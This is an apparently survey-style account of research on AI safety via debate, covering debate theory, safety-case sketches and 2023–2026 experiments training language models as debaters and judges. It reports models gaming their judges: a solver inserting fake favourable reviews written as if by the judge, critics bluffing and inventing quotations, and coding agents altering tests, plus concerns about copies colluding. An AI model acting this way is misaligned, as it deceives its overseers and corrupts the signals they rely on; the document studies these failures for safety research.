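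The arguments that do qualify were already the easier ones. Barnes and Christiano had noted in 2020 that random checks work on an argument that still holds when it contains a few mistakes. In a two-out-of-three argument ten rounds deep, a false conclusion needs at least 1,024 false claims among the 59,049 at the bottom, so a random check finds one about once in 58 tries, as in the table. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent in *How to Avoid Debate*, proving that one untrusted prover is enough if the conclusion stays the same when a small share of the human answers change. If the conclusion holds with 1% of them wrong, the checker needs on the order of a hundred human answers.

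They regard this as an advantage, because debate needs two equally able models, at least one of which has to be truthful. Their method does not extend to fragile arguments, and they cite a proof that no method with a single prover can verify every computation that relies on a black box. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, a lone checker has to check them all, so it helps to have an opponent who can point to a wrong one.

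What prover–estimator debate adds is protection against a liar who uses a fragile argument. Random checks would nearly always let such an argument through. Under the new rules, Alice gains almost nothing from it. That is a real improvement in soundness over recursive debate, and Pfau was right that it was news. But an honest Alice whose only argument is fragile has no guarantee either, which was Barnes's complaint. The position by 2026 was roughly this:

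| The honest argument | Can the honest side rely on winning? |
|---|---|
| Short enough to write out in full | Yes, in doubly-efficient debate |
| Too long, but with much independent evidence | Yes, in prover–estimator debate |
| Too long and fragile, though the debaters could find any flaw | Yes with the original recursion, but the judge has no sure way to recognise the case |
| Too long and fragile, and the debaters could not find a flaw | Not under any of these rules |

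One of Barnes's two broad hopes for the last two rows was that they seldom matter in practice. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to build for most claims, and most things a debater knows may have a compact, stable argument. She thought it plausible that her human debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. She also saw counterexamples. A model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may know what a sentence means but have no compact argument for it.

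Her other hope is a protocol that can tell the last two rows apart. In the RSA example, the debaters would quickly spot a false lemma about the primality test, but not a false claim about where the factors lie. A protocol that could detect this difference would let the judge trust some long and fragile arguments. It still would not help with knowledge for which a model has no argument that people can follow.

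Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of theorem X, which the judge could not see, and argue over whether it uses theorem Y. The dishonest debater could describe a correct proof that is not in the book. The honest debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was not sure what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes and Irving both wanted more experiments with people, and Irving thought that studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

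### When Alice knows more than Bob

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. In the example with four sub-claims, she could then pick one she knows to be true, say that 75% is too low, and gain 0.25 every time. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with the same know-how, as when both are copies of one model. He thought Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if he could also see her reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails, and she may be able to steer through arguments in ways Bob cannot counter.

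This also limits the cross-examination of copies and the other methods that protect the weaker side, because they work on what a debater says and cannot give Bob knowledge that only Alice has.

### An attempt to train on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover–estimator debate. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, and debated claims about the stories in the QuALITY dataset. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned after every batch of debates to match its probabilities to the stand-in judge's verdicts, while the prover learned from its rewards after every fifth batch. This follows the theorists' advice to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces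 something close to the estimator's best reply.

Training changed very little. The estimator was correct about 60% of the time throughout, and the size of its errors fluctuated from batch to batch. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In one debate recorded after training, the sub-claims had little connection to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, though it had access to the story.

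Guan and Hou match each failure to an assumption of the theory: the estimator never became accurate, the prover's arguments were not stable, neither side approached its best reply, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They conclude that training does not automatically find honesty, even when the rules make it the best strategy. This general warning is sound, and it fits with the proof that Bob's strategy exists, which gives no way to compute that strategy. Their evidence does not support their further claim that the failures are structural and not a matter of scale. The prover barely changed, so the results cannot show where the incentives lead, and the paper lists model size first among its limitations.

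Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscation, and they do not treat the result as a refutation. The estimator's failure may be the most informative part, because its task was easier than the one in the theory. It learned from a verdict on each sub-claim, which nobody would have in real use. Nobody can test the incentives until the models can break a claim into relevant parts and assign sensible probabilities to them. Guan and Hou propose to establish those abilities first, then train the prover against a frozen estimator, and leave obfuscation until last.

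### How much the judge has to read

Another line of theory deals with the judge's time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to reach the right verdict every time. They prove that for every problem debate can settle in principle, this number is proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits. Their method applies cross-examination to the judge's own work, with Alice writing out the whole calculation the judge would have made.

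They also show that the judge cannot read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log n bits, and letting the judge toss coins does not lower that number in the cases that matter most. Proving that some ordinary problem requires even slightly more than log n bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, the study of how large a circuit a computation requires, where progress has been very slow.

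The result doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, since it again assumes all-powerful debaters. The count also leaves out the length of the transcript, which Alice has to write and Bob has to read. The judge can therefore read very little, but the hard part is still what the debaters know and can write down.

### Judges who make mistakes

In all these theorems the judge's answers define the truth. Another reader of the 2025 summary, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people are consistently biased, for instance if they find any claim with a gloomy tone improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she can choose gloomy or cheerful wording, whichever helps her. Bob then loses either way, because predicting the biased verdict makes his own estimates inconsistent, and keeping them consistent means disagreeing with the judge.

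Irving accepted that this was a big issue. He treats debate as a fast way to reach the conclusion people would have reached by going through the entire argument. If that conclusion would have been wrong, debate cannot be expected to correct the error, although some protocols might resist some kinds of consistent error. The theory of doubly-efficient debate had already left open the similar question of whether debate can cope with a judge who answers a limited set of questions wrongly.

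*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests experimentally whether deliberately chosen rhetoric helps one side in debates with known right answers. Its review of earlier research notes that even trained judges give too much weight to the first figure they hear, suffer from hindsight bias and make statistical errors.

Juries are one possible remedy, and that review describes both their benefits and their weaknesses. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 92% of the time. If they all share one bias, the majority shares it too, and a debater who exploits it can win every vote. Voting over evidence needs the same independence. In Carro and colleagues' study, three copies of one model became less accurate after they discussed a debate, while panels of different models became more accurate. Chen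 and colleagues also rely on asking several people, or rephrasing the question, to make human answers robust.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Operators in safety-critical industries have long had to write them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one at the UK AI Security Institute for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent by debate to make it honest, and would go on training it while it was in use. The argument has four premises:

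1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

None of these premises has been proved, and the sketch is meant to set out what research still has to establish. Premise 1 requires that the agent explored its options fully in training and did not hold back, which cannot be established from reward figures alone. Guan and Hou's models never got good enough at the game to test it. Prover–estimator debate would support premise 2 if the honest arguments are stable, the debaters know the same things, and the judges do not share a bias that debaters can exploit. Even then, the theorem allows wrong answers on a few per cent of questions, so the safety case also depends on premise 4. That premise is plausible for research in which many small results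 add up, and much less plausible where one false result could do the damage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their protocol a useful contribution to this safety case and say that the case has many more holes to fill.

The experiments test only part of the second premise. Elasky and colleagues say their study of critics and weaker judges tests one narrow prerequisite, whether debate gives the judge a more accurate signal on tasks with checkable answers.

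*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also objects to the form of the argument. It argues that work on alignment safety cases has borrowed the term from industries such as aviation but departed from their practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished system at release. Buhl and colleagues' plan for continued training partly answers this objection, but it too starts with a trained model and is meant to establish whether the developer can trust it.

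## Training models by debate, 2023 to 2026

The first two premises of that safety case concern a model after training. Guan and Hou's small models barely changed when trained on prover–estimator debate. Other groups had more success with simpler rules. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic and New York University trained debaters on the hidden-passage task and measured whether judges became more accurate. In 2026, three groups came closer to the original proposal by letting the model choose its own answer and measuring whether that answer was correct more often.

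### Reward hacking

Inference-only debates cannot show what happens when training repeatedly rewards a model for winning. If the model learns tactics that fool the judge, a judge who was accurate at the start of training can be useless by the end.

In reward hacking, a model learns to raise its score without doing the task any better. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as a rise in the measured reward while the true preference, which nobody observes directly, falls. When the reward is a judge's verdict, reward hacking takes the form of judge hacking.

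The problem is most pressing in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human raters. Developers use AI judges because many tasks have no automatic test and one attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, too much for people to read. In a post about their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they expect each generation of models to supply the reward for training the next, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The researchers suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

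They also worry about what else a model learns from successful cheating. A coding agent that earns reward by altering the tests it has to pass may come to act as if the ends justify the means in other work too. They see the main safety benefit of debate as the chance that an opponent could catch cheating before training reinforces it. They put less weight on using debate to teach honesty directly.

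### Anthropic's debaters

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 following a plan Anthropic had drawn up with New York University. The plan dropped recursion. The judge would read the whole debate, learn to judge through training, and could leave a debate undecided. This option was meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, since a judge who could not follow either side would not have to pick one.

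The questions came from the QuALITY stories, with 1,586 for training and 500 for testing. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's, because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents.

The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured one side. If the judge gave one answer 80% and the other 20%, the winning statement received a reward of about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 80/20, and the losing one received −1.4. The same model wrote both statements, so each debate gave it one example to repeat and one to avoid. In some runs Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. A second, "blind" judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments.

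| Training step | Judge reading the debates | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The debaters became more persuasive, and selecting the best of several drafts increased this further. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The figures for each judge are averages over debaters of every strength, so the improvement in the table came from teaching the judge with known answers, which don't exist for questions that nobody can answer. Radhakrishnan thought the weak effect of debating skill probably reflected the limits of the models at the time.

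### Rewarding debaters for the judge's confidence

New York University's Alignment Research Group studied the same question with open models. It first reported on debates among 16 debaters of varying skill, in which each debater gave one speech. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but they were also more accurate with stronger consultants, who had never trained against an opponent.

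The group then moved to debates with two speeches per side, which Arnesen, Rein and Michael describe in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. It agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time, and it was overconfident in the probabilities it stated. So the researchers first trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments until its confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

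To train the debaters they adapted direct preference optimisation. This method takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. The ordinary version records only which response was better. The adapted version also uses how much better it was:

1. At each turn, the debater writes two speeches for the same side.
2. The debate continues to the end from each speech.
3. The judge's average final confidence in that side becomes the speech's reward.
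4. Training targets a preference between the two speeches that depends on the difference in reward.

With the setting used for debate, a speech with a reward of 0.80 gets a target preference of about 80% over one with a reward of 0.60. Its target preference over a speech with a reward of 0.78 is about 53%, so the model learns very little from near-ties.

The fully trained debater beat its starting model in 82.5% of debates. Judges were four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with untrained ones, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but the judges they advised became no more accurate.

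After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in a second speech had already appeared in the first. The debaters' skill carried over to another judge, GPT-4o. The two judges' rankings of debaters had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that consultants had learned tricks specific to the judge they trained against.

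Arnesen and colleagues then varied how the judge received the consultants' speeches to test where the benefit of debate came from. They averaged the results over all stages of training.

| What the judge saw | Judge correct |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Consultants for both answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Consultants for both answers, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

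Most of the gain came from hearing a case for each answer. Letting the debaters reply to each other added at most two points, and debates with one speech a side did as well as debates with two. The 2018 argument for debate depends on refutation, and these debaters either refuted each other poorly or made refutations that did not help the judge.

Neither this experiment nor Anthropic's could show whether debate makes a model more truthful, because the researchers assigned the sides and each model practised defending wrong answers as often as right ones.

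### Selection as a stand-in for training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment let the model choose its answer in 2026, but imitated training instead of carrying it out. Their method extends best-of-N selection:

1. A model, the proposer, writes 50 solutions to a problem.
2. A critic writes 50 criticisms of each solution.
3. A weaker judge reads each solution with each criticism and gives a probability that the solution is right.
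4. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers give more weight to the criticisms that lowered the judge's score most.
5. To imitate a trained proposer, they give more weight to the solutions that kept high scores.
6. They check how often the favoured solutions are correct.

This separates the effect of training the proposer from the effect of training the critic. With 20 rebuttals to each criticism, one problem takes more than 50,000 calls to the debating model and costs about $500. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters on 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

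Selecting solutions by the judge's ratings alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, it led to reward hacking: the judge approved more solutions, but fewer were correct. Adding a critic reversed the reward hacking on programming and reduced it on the proofs. Letting the proposer rebut the critic helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

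Making the critic stronger had almost no effect. An ordinary model told to criticise did about as well as one selected for winning, so most of the benefit came from having any criticism at all. Gould and colleagues call the comparison a null result but do not consider it settled, because their method becomes too noisy to detect small gains as the selection gets stronger. The method also treats each problem separately, whereas in real training a model can discover a trick that fools the judge on every problem, and a critic might need training to counter it.

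### A critic that learned to bluff

Wells and colleagues (2026) did train both the proposer and the critic, in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. One copy of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, proposed solutions to harder questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Another copy criticised the solutions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each one was right.

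The proposer's answers improved. With the small judge, the final accuracy of the proposer trained by debate was between those of proposers trained on the judge's verdict alone and on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the methods reached about the same accuracy because that judge was nearly always right at the start.

The critic, however, learned to condemn every solution. It called correct solutions incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotional language, and this persuaded the small judge. In the version with four statements, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution in its first reply and then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training, mostly because it rejected correct solutions.

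The rules explain this. The critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution, so it had no reason to admit that one was correct, and it also had the last word. Wells and colleagues suggested penalising criticisms that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether these changes would make debate robust or only move the problem elsewhere.

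The experiment was small, with one random seed for the main comparison. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave room for improvement.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a harder test, using competition mathematics similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and a stronger model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a fixed, smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

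A round of training went like this:

1. Alice, the generator, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a criticism. Bob is the same model with different instructions.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, independently.
4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

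Bob also lost reward if he exceeded a word limit. The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which Alice faced the judge without Bob, and with training on the true answers, which served as an approximate upper limit on performance. The two versions with a judge used the true answers only to measure progress, because debate is meant for tasks where true answers aren't available.

They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a judge who does no better than chance. An invented example shows why this is better than a simple approval rate. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct.

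| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Alice's average reward | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Later, with hacking | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Alice's reward has risen by 25 points although she solves no more problems, and the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

The baseline followed this pattern. The judge's coefficient fell steadily, Alice's reward kept rising, and her accuracy climbed to a peak and then declined. With Bob in the game, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off at a higher peak instead of falling. These were the peaks on problems held out from training:

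| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The paper's headline figure, that debate recovers 45% of the performance gap, comes from this table. Training on true answers beat the judge alone by 4.67 points before rounding. Debate beat the judge alone by 2.11 points, which is 45% of 4.67.

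That percentage is uncertain because only one run used the true answers. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than the baseline's, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

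The paper puts less weight on the two-point gain than on the lack of a decline afterwards. Finding the baseline's peak requires an answer key. Without one, a developer would see the reward rise and keep training while the model got worse. The paper is therefore good evidence that an opponent can keep a judge useful for longer, but only modest evidence that debate produces a better model than stopping the baseline's training at its peak.

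The researchers also checked whether the players were still learning by matching each Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles the 2018 proposal had warned might occur, in which debaters forget how to catch lies and lying returns.

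### What Alice and Bob learned

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert favourable reviews into her solutions, written as if by the judge or by Bob, who was absent from that version. About 90% of her solutions contained these fake reviews by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top of the pile. At lunch, someone learns that letter 8 has already been typed. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 would always come next. She added that Bob could find no flaws, that the judge would follow easily, and that it was an "easy win".

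The judge approved the answer, but it is wrong. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and adding these up over every possible pile gives 704.

Alice did not develop these habits when Bob was present, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which often convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble over the wording of the problem, but this seldom worked. In one debate Alice tried to find the minimum of an expression by setting a quantity to the edge of its allowed range. Bob replied that at that value an equation has only one real solution, while the problem needs three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with Bob and ruled against her.

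In another debate, Alice was right. Bob claimed she had contradicted herself about a special case, but the judge checked her steps and rejected the objection.

Bob was instructed to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded anything, because he was rewarded only for rejections. A version of Bob instructed to make the strongest case against Alice ended up behaving the same way.

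### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. Alice alone quickly hacked this judge. Adding Bob's criticism helped, and letting Alice rebut it helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the stronger judge, where a rebuttal had made no difference.

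This supports the idea that longer debates make up for a weaker judge, though the transcripts are less encouraging. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the question. Alice replied with capital letters and accusations of her own. The judge still did better after reading her rebuttal and seemed to pay closer attention to the mathematics.

In a second test the researchers told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she obeyed clumsily, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This happened with and without a critic, because solving the problem was the easier way to win the judge's approval. The advantage of debate was again that the judge was more robust after training.

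When Bob was told to mislead the weakened judge as well, he kept fabricating errors throughout training, and the judge performed worse. Alice still improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob.

The researchers describe these instructions as a mild test. A model that drops an instruction when following it no longer helps may be quite unlike one that has acquired a hidden aim of its own and knows it is in training. They left the second case to future work.

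### Does the critic have to be trained?

The two 2026 results conflict on whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues found that an untrained critic did nearly as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, debate against a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic, Bob, must train alongside Alice.

The difference may arise because thousands of steps of training can teach Alice to impersonate the judge on every problem, whereas selecting among 50 solutions to one problem cannot. A further experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that such tricks generalize easily. With only a fifth of the training problems, the baseline hacked the judge sooner. Much of the reward Alice earned on her training problems also carried over to new ones, more than when she trained on true answers. The researchers' explanation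 is that a judge's weakness is the same on every problem, while each piece of mathematics is useful only on some.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A hack that depends on one particular answer stays within the training set, while one that depends on the form of an answer spreads beyond it. The paper also found that a jury of judges does not fix every such weakness, since the trained model learns to refuse if the judges share a doubt. An opponent that learns during training could respond to a hack based on form as soon as it appears, which a fixed critic may fail to do. Neither group has tested this explanation directly.

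Training the critic also has limits. In one experiment the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for correctly labelling her solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So Bob could tell right solutions from wrong ones, which Elasky and colleagues had found to be a condition for debate to help, but he struggled to convince the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

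### The word limit and other costs

Debate worked at Google DeepMind only because the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticisms. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the criticisms grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. At 150 words, Bob still used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy held.

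The researchers write that with current models and rules, debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit is a crude restriction because it also stops Bob, the critic, from fully explaining a subtle error. He can often identify the faulty step in a solution to a competition problem in 100 words, but an error in a long research report might take far more, and the judge may not understand a brief objection.

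Mathematics made the test easier in one way, because every problem had one correct answer and a false objection could be refuted. A judge may have much less to check against when the dispute is over whether a summary is fair or a piece of research is sound. The test was harder in another way, because the judge ruled only on Alice's final answer. If Bob found a faulty step, the answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. That removes some of the advantage that debate is supposed to give a weak judge.

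Debate also trained more slowly than the baseline. Alice took longer to reach her peak because half of each batch trained Bob and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable. Using separate models for Alice and Bob would avoid interference between the roles but double the memory required.

The judge and the debaters were also closely related models from the same company, and a person supervising a superhuman system might fail in other ways. Carro and colleagues found that their weaker models mostly gained little from reading debates. They doubt that developers can rely on such models as judges in fully automated training, and they call the exploitation of judges an open problem. The Google DeepMind team does not know why debate kept its judge stable, or why Alice's accuracy stopped short of the accuracy achieved with true answers.

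### Why a lying critic may be acceptable

After training, the developer keeps only the ability to write Alice's first answer. Bob and the rebuttals exist to make the reward more accurate. The 2018 proposal similarly expected a finished system to answer without debating. The researchers compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, the method works as intended even if Bob lies, provided that Alice's answers become more correct.

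Under the 2018 rules, both debaters could agree on a true answer. But here Bob earns nothing when the judge accepts Alice's answer, so he has to attack even correct solutions.

Whether Bob's lies damage training depends on how they affect right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and Bob's bluffs reduce these figures to 40% and 10%. The judge would reject far more right answers, but Alice would still learn to prefer them, because they would be approved four times as often as wrong ones. This is consistent with what Wells and colleagues saw, when the proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

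If the bluffs lead the judge to approve 5% of answers of either kind, Alice has nothing to learn from. The runs without a word limit seem to have ended up close to this. A lying critic is therefore tolerable only while the judge finds real objections more convincing than invented ones.

Bob's honesty also matters even when Alice's answers improve, because Alice and Bob are the same model and every successful bluff rewards that model for deceiving the judge. Google DeepMind itself argues for debate on the grounds that rewarding a model for cheating can spoil its behaviour elsewhere. Its researchers measured mathematical accuracy, so their results do not show whether Bob's habits carried over into the model's other behaviour. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but, as already mentioned, would take more memory.

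Discarding Bob also means nobody checks the finished model's answers by debate. The researchers think such checks would be unsafe with a model that might already be misaligned, because two copies could cooperate to fool the judge. They start with models that do not yet collude and give the players opposing rewards from the beginning. They suggest that a developer who wanted to catch bad behaviour in use could first train a model by debate and then occasionally run the whole debate on its answers.

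## What made the revival possible

Five developments could explain why debate came back after 2022:

- Language models learned to argue.
- Researchers settled on tasks where the judge reliably knew less than the debaters and the experimenters knew the answer.
- Researchers began to count a gain over a baseline as progress, where OpenAI had wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.
- More people and money went into alignment research.
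- Developers began to train models on other models' verdicts, and the trained models learned to fool their judges.

Any of these factors that was necessary for a piece of work must have been present when that work was done. The table shows whether four of the five were present. It omits the fifth, people and money, because they grew gradually.

| Work | Did models argue? | Did the judge know less, with known answers? | Was the test a gain over a baseline? | Were fooled model judges the motive? |
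|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's physics debates, 2019–2020 | No | Yes, judges lacked understanding | At first, then a 90% target | No |
| New York's written arguments, 2022 | No | Partly, judges could skim the story | Yes | No |
| New York's long debates, 2023 | Only in a side experiment | Yes, the story was hidden | Yes | No |
| Debate theory, 2023–2026 | No | Not needed | No, proofs | No |
| Training debaters, 2023–2024 | Yes | Yes, the story was hidden | Yes | No |
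| Untrained models debating, 2024–2026 | Yes | Depends on the task | Yes | In some of the 2026 work |
| Training by debate, 2026 | Yes | Yes, the judge was a weaker model | Yes | Yes |

No column has a "yes" in every row from 2023 on, so no single development explains the whole revival.

### Models that could argue

Debate's inventors wanted language models before any existed that could debate. Irving told Filan that he, Christiano and Amodei first turned to language at OpenAI because their safety methods had come to require people and machines to talk problems through. Interest in methods like debate was therefore one reason for the work on language models, and it also benefited from that work.

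Models were not usable as debaters until about 2023. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk he gave a few weeks after the 2023 New York results came out, Bowman said that models had first become able to attempt the hidden-passage task only nine months earlier. His group had used people because the models were not reliable enough to be interesting. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed for similar reasons, and its 2023 project aimed to find out whether a model at the level of Claude 2 was good enough for this research. By early 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had reported three-round debates between models.

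By 2024 models could write one competent case for an answer, support it with quotations and perhaps reply to an objection. That was enough for the new experiments, but in June 2026 Irving told Reed, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that models' accuracy still decayed after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Irving's remark fits the experiments in which extra rounds helped judges little or not at all. The long, narrowing debates of the 2018 theory remain almost untried with models.

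### Tasks that keep the judge in the dark

OpenAI's team had struggled to find suitable physics questions. Bowman's group did not need a similar search because it had built its own dataset, QuALITY.

OpenAI had tried the hidden-passage task in 2019 but preferred physics as the more realistic test. When researchers took up the task again in 2023, they gave realism less weight. Anthropic's update says that a gap in ability between judge and debater is probably closer to the situation that matters, but that a gap in information was more likely to work with the models available at the time.

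At DeepMind, meanwhile, Irving was moving toward more open-ended questions. He told Filan that his earlier work had used summarisation because it looked like a closed task, in which a judge needs only the article and the summary. But a good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and many summaries in one dataset contained currency conversions that the writers had looked up elsewhere. He built GopherCite, which answers with quotations from the web, partly so that people could ask whatever they wanted, and he trusted this kind of safety research more when the questions were unrestricted. By mid-2022 this approach had produced useful components but no full debates. The New York group accepted a much narrower task and had a positive result about a year later.

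The New York experiments of 2022 and 2023 come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same group used the same dataset and human debaters both times. Debate helped only in the 2023 experiments, when the judges could not see the story, but the format and the baseline had also changed, so the improvement can't be confidently attributed to hiding the story.

Hidden stories also limit what researchers can learn. Bowman pointed out that in a long enough debate, the debaters will quote the entire story and the judge can just read it. His group therefore helped build GPQA, a set of science questions that specialists can answer but scientists from other fields mostly cannot, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. At the time, GPT-4 with a search tool got 39% right. Kenton and colleagues later included GPQA among their tasks, but debate clearly helped their judges only when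 there was a hidden text to quote.

### What counts as success

OpenAI's team first planned to compare debate with baselines, but dropped that plan in favour of the 90% target. The best-known results of the revival fall short of that target. Judges were right in 84% of the 2023 debates between people. In Khan and colleagues' debates between models, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%.

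Anthropic's criteria were even more modest. Its judge had to beat the "blind" judge, but the researchers did not particularly aim to match a judge who could read the passage. A weak baseline can also make debate look better than it is. Michael observed that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment was far too easy for a consultant to exploit, since it believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

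Bowman still wanted answers that people could trust, and he called the 84% figure both reassuring and worrying. Even after months of practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, and he saw no easy way to fix this. He planned to let judges leave a debate at 50–50 when neither side had made a complete case, and to demand accuracy only when they decided. The debates between models came fairly close to that goal, since human judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident.

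The disagreement over standards became public in 2025, in the online discussion of prover–estimator debate. Barnes, who had run the OpenAI experiments, wrote that she wanted future experiments to use better-informed and well-trained human judges who engage deeply. She wanted to test whether a judge "get[s] the correct answer with very high reliability", rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The second kind of test needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

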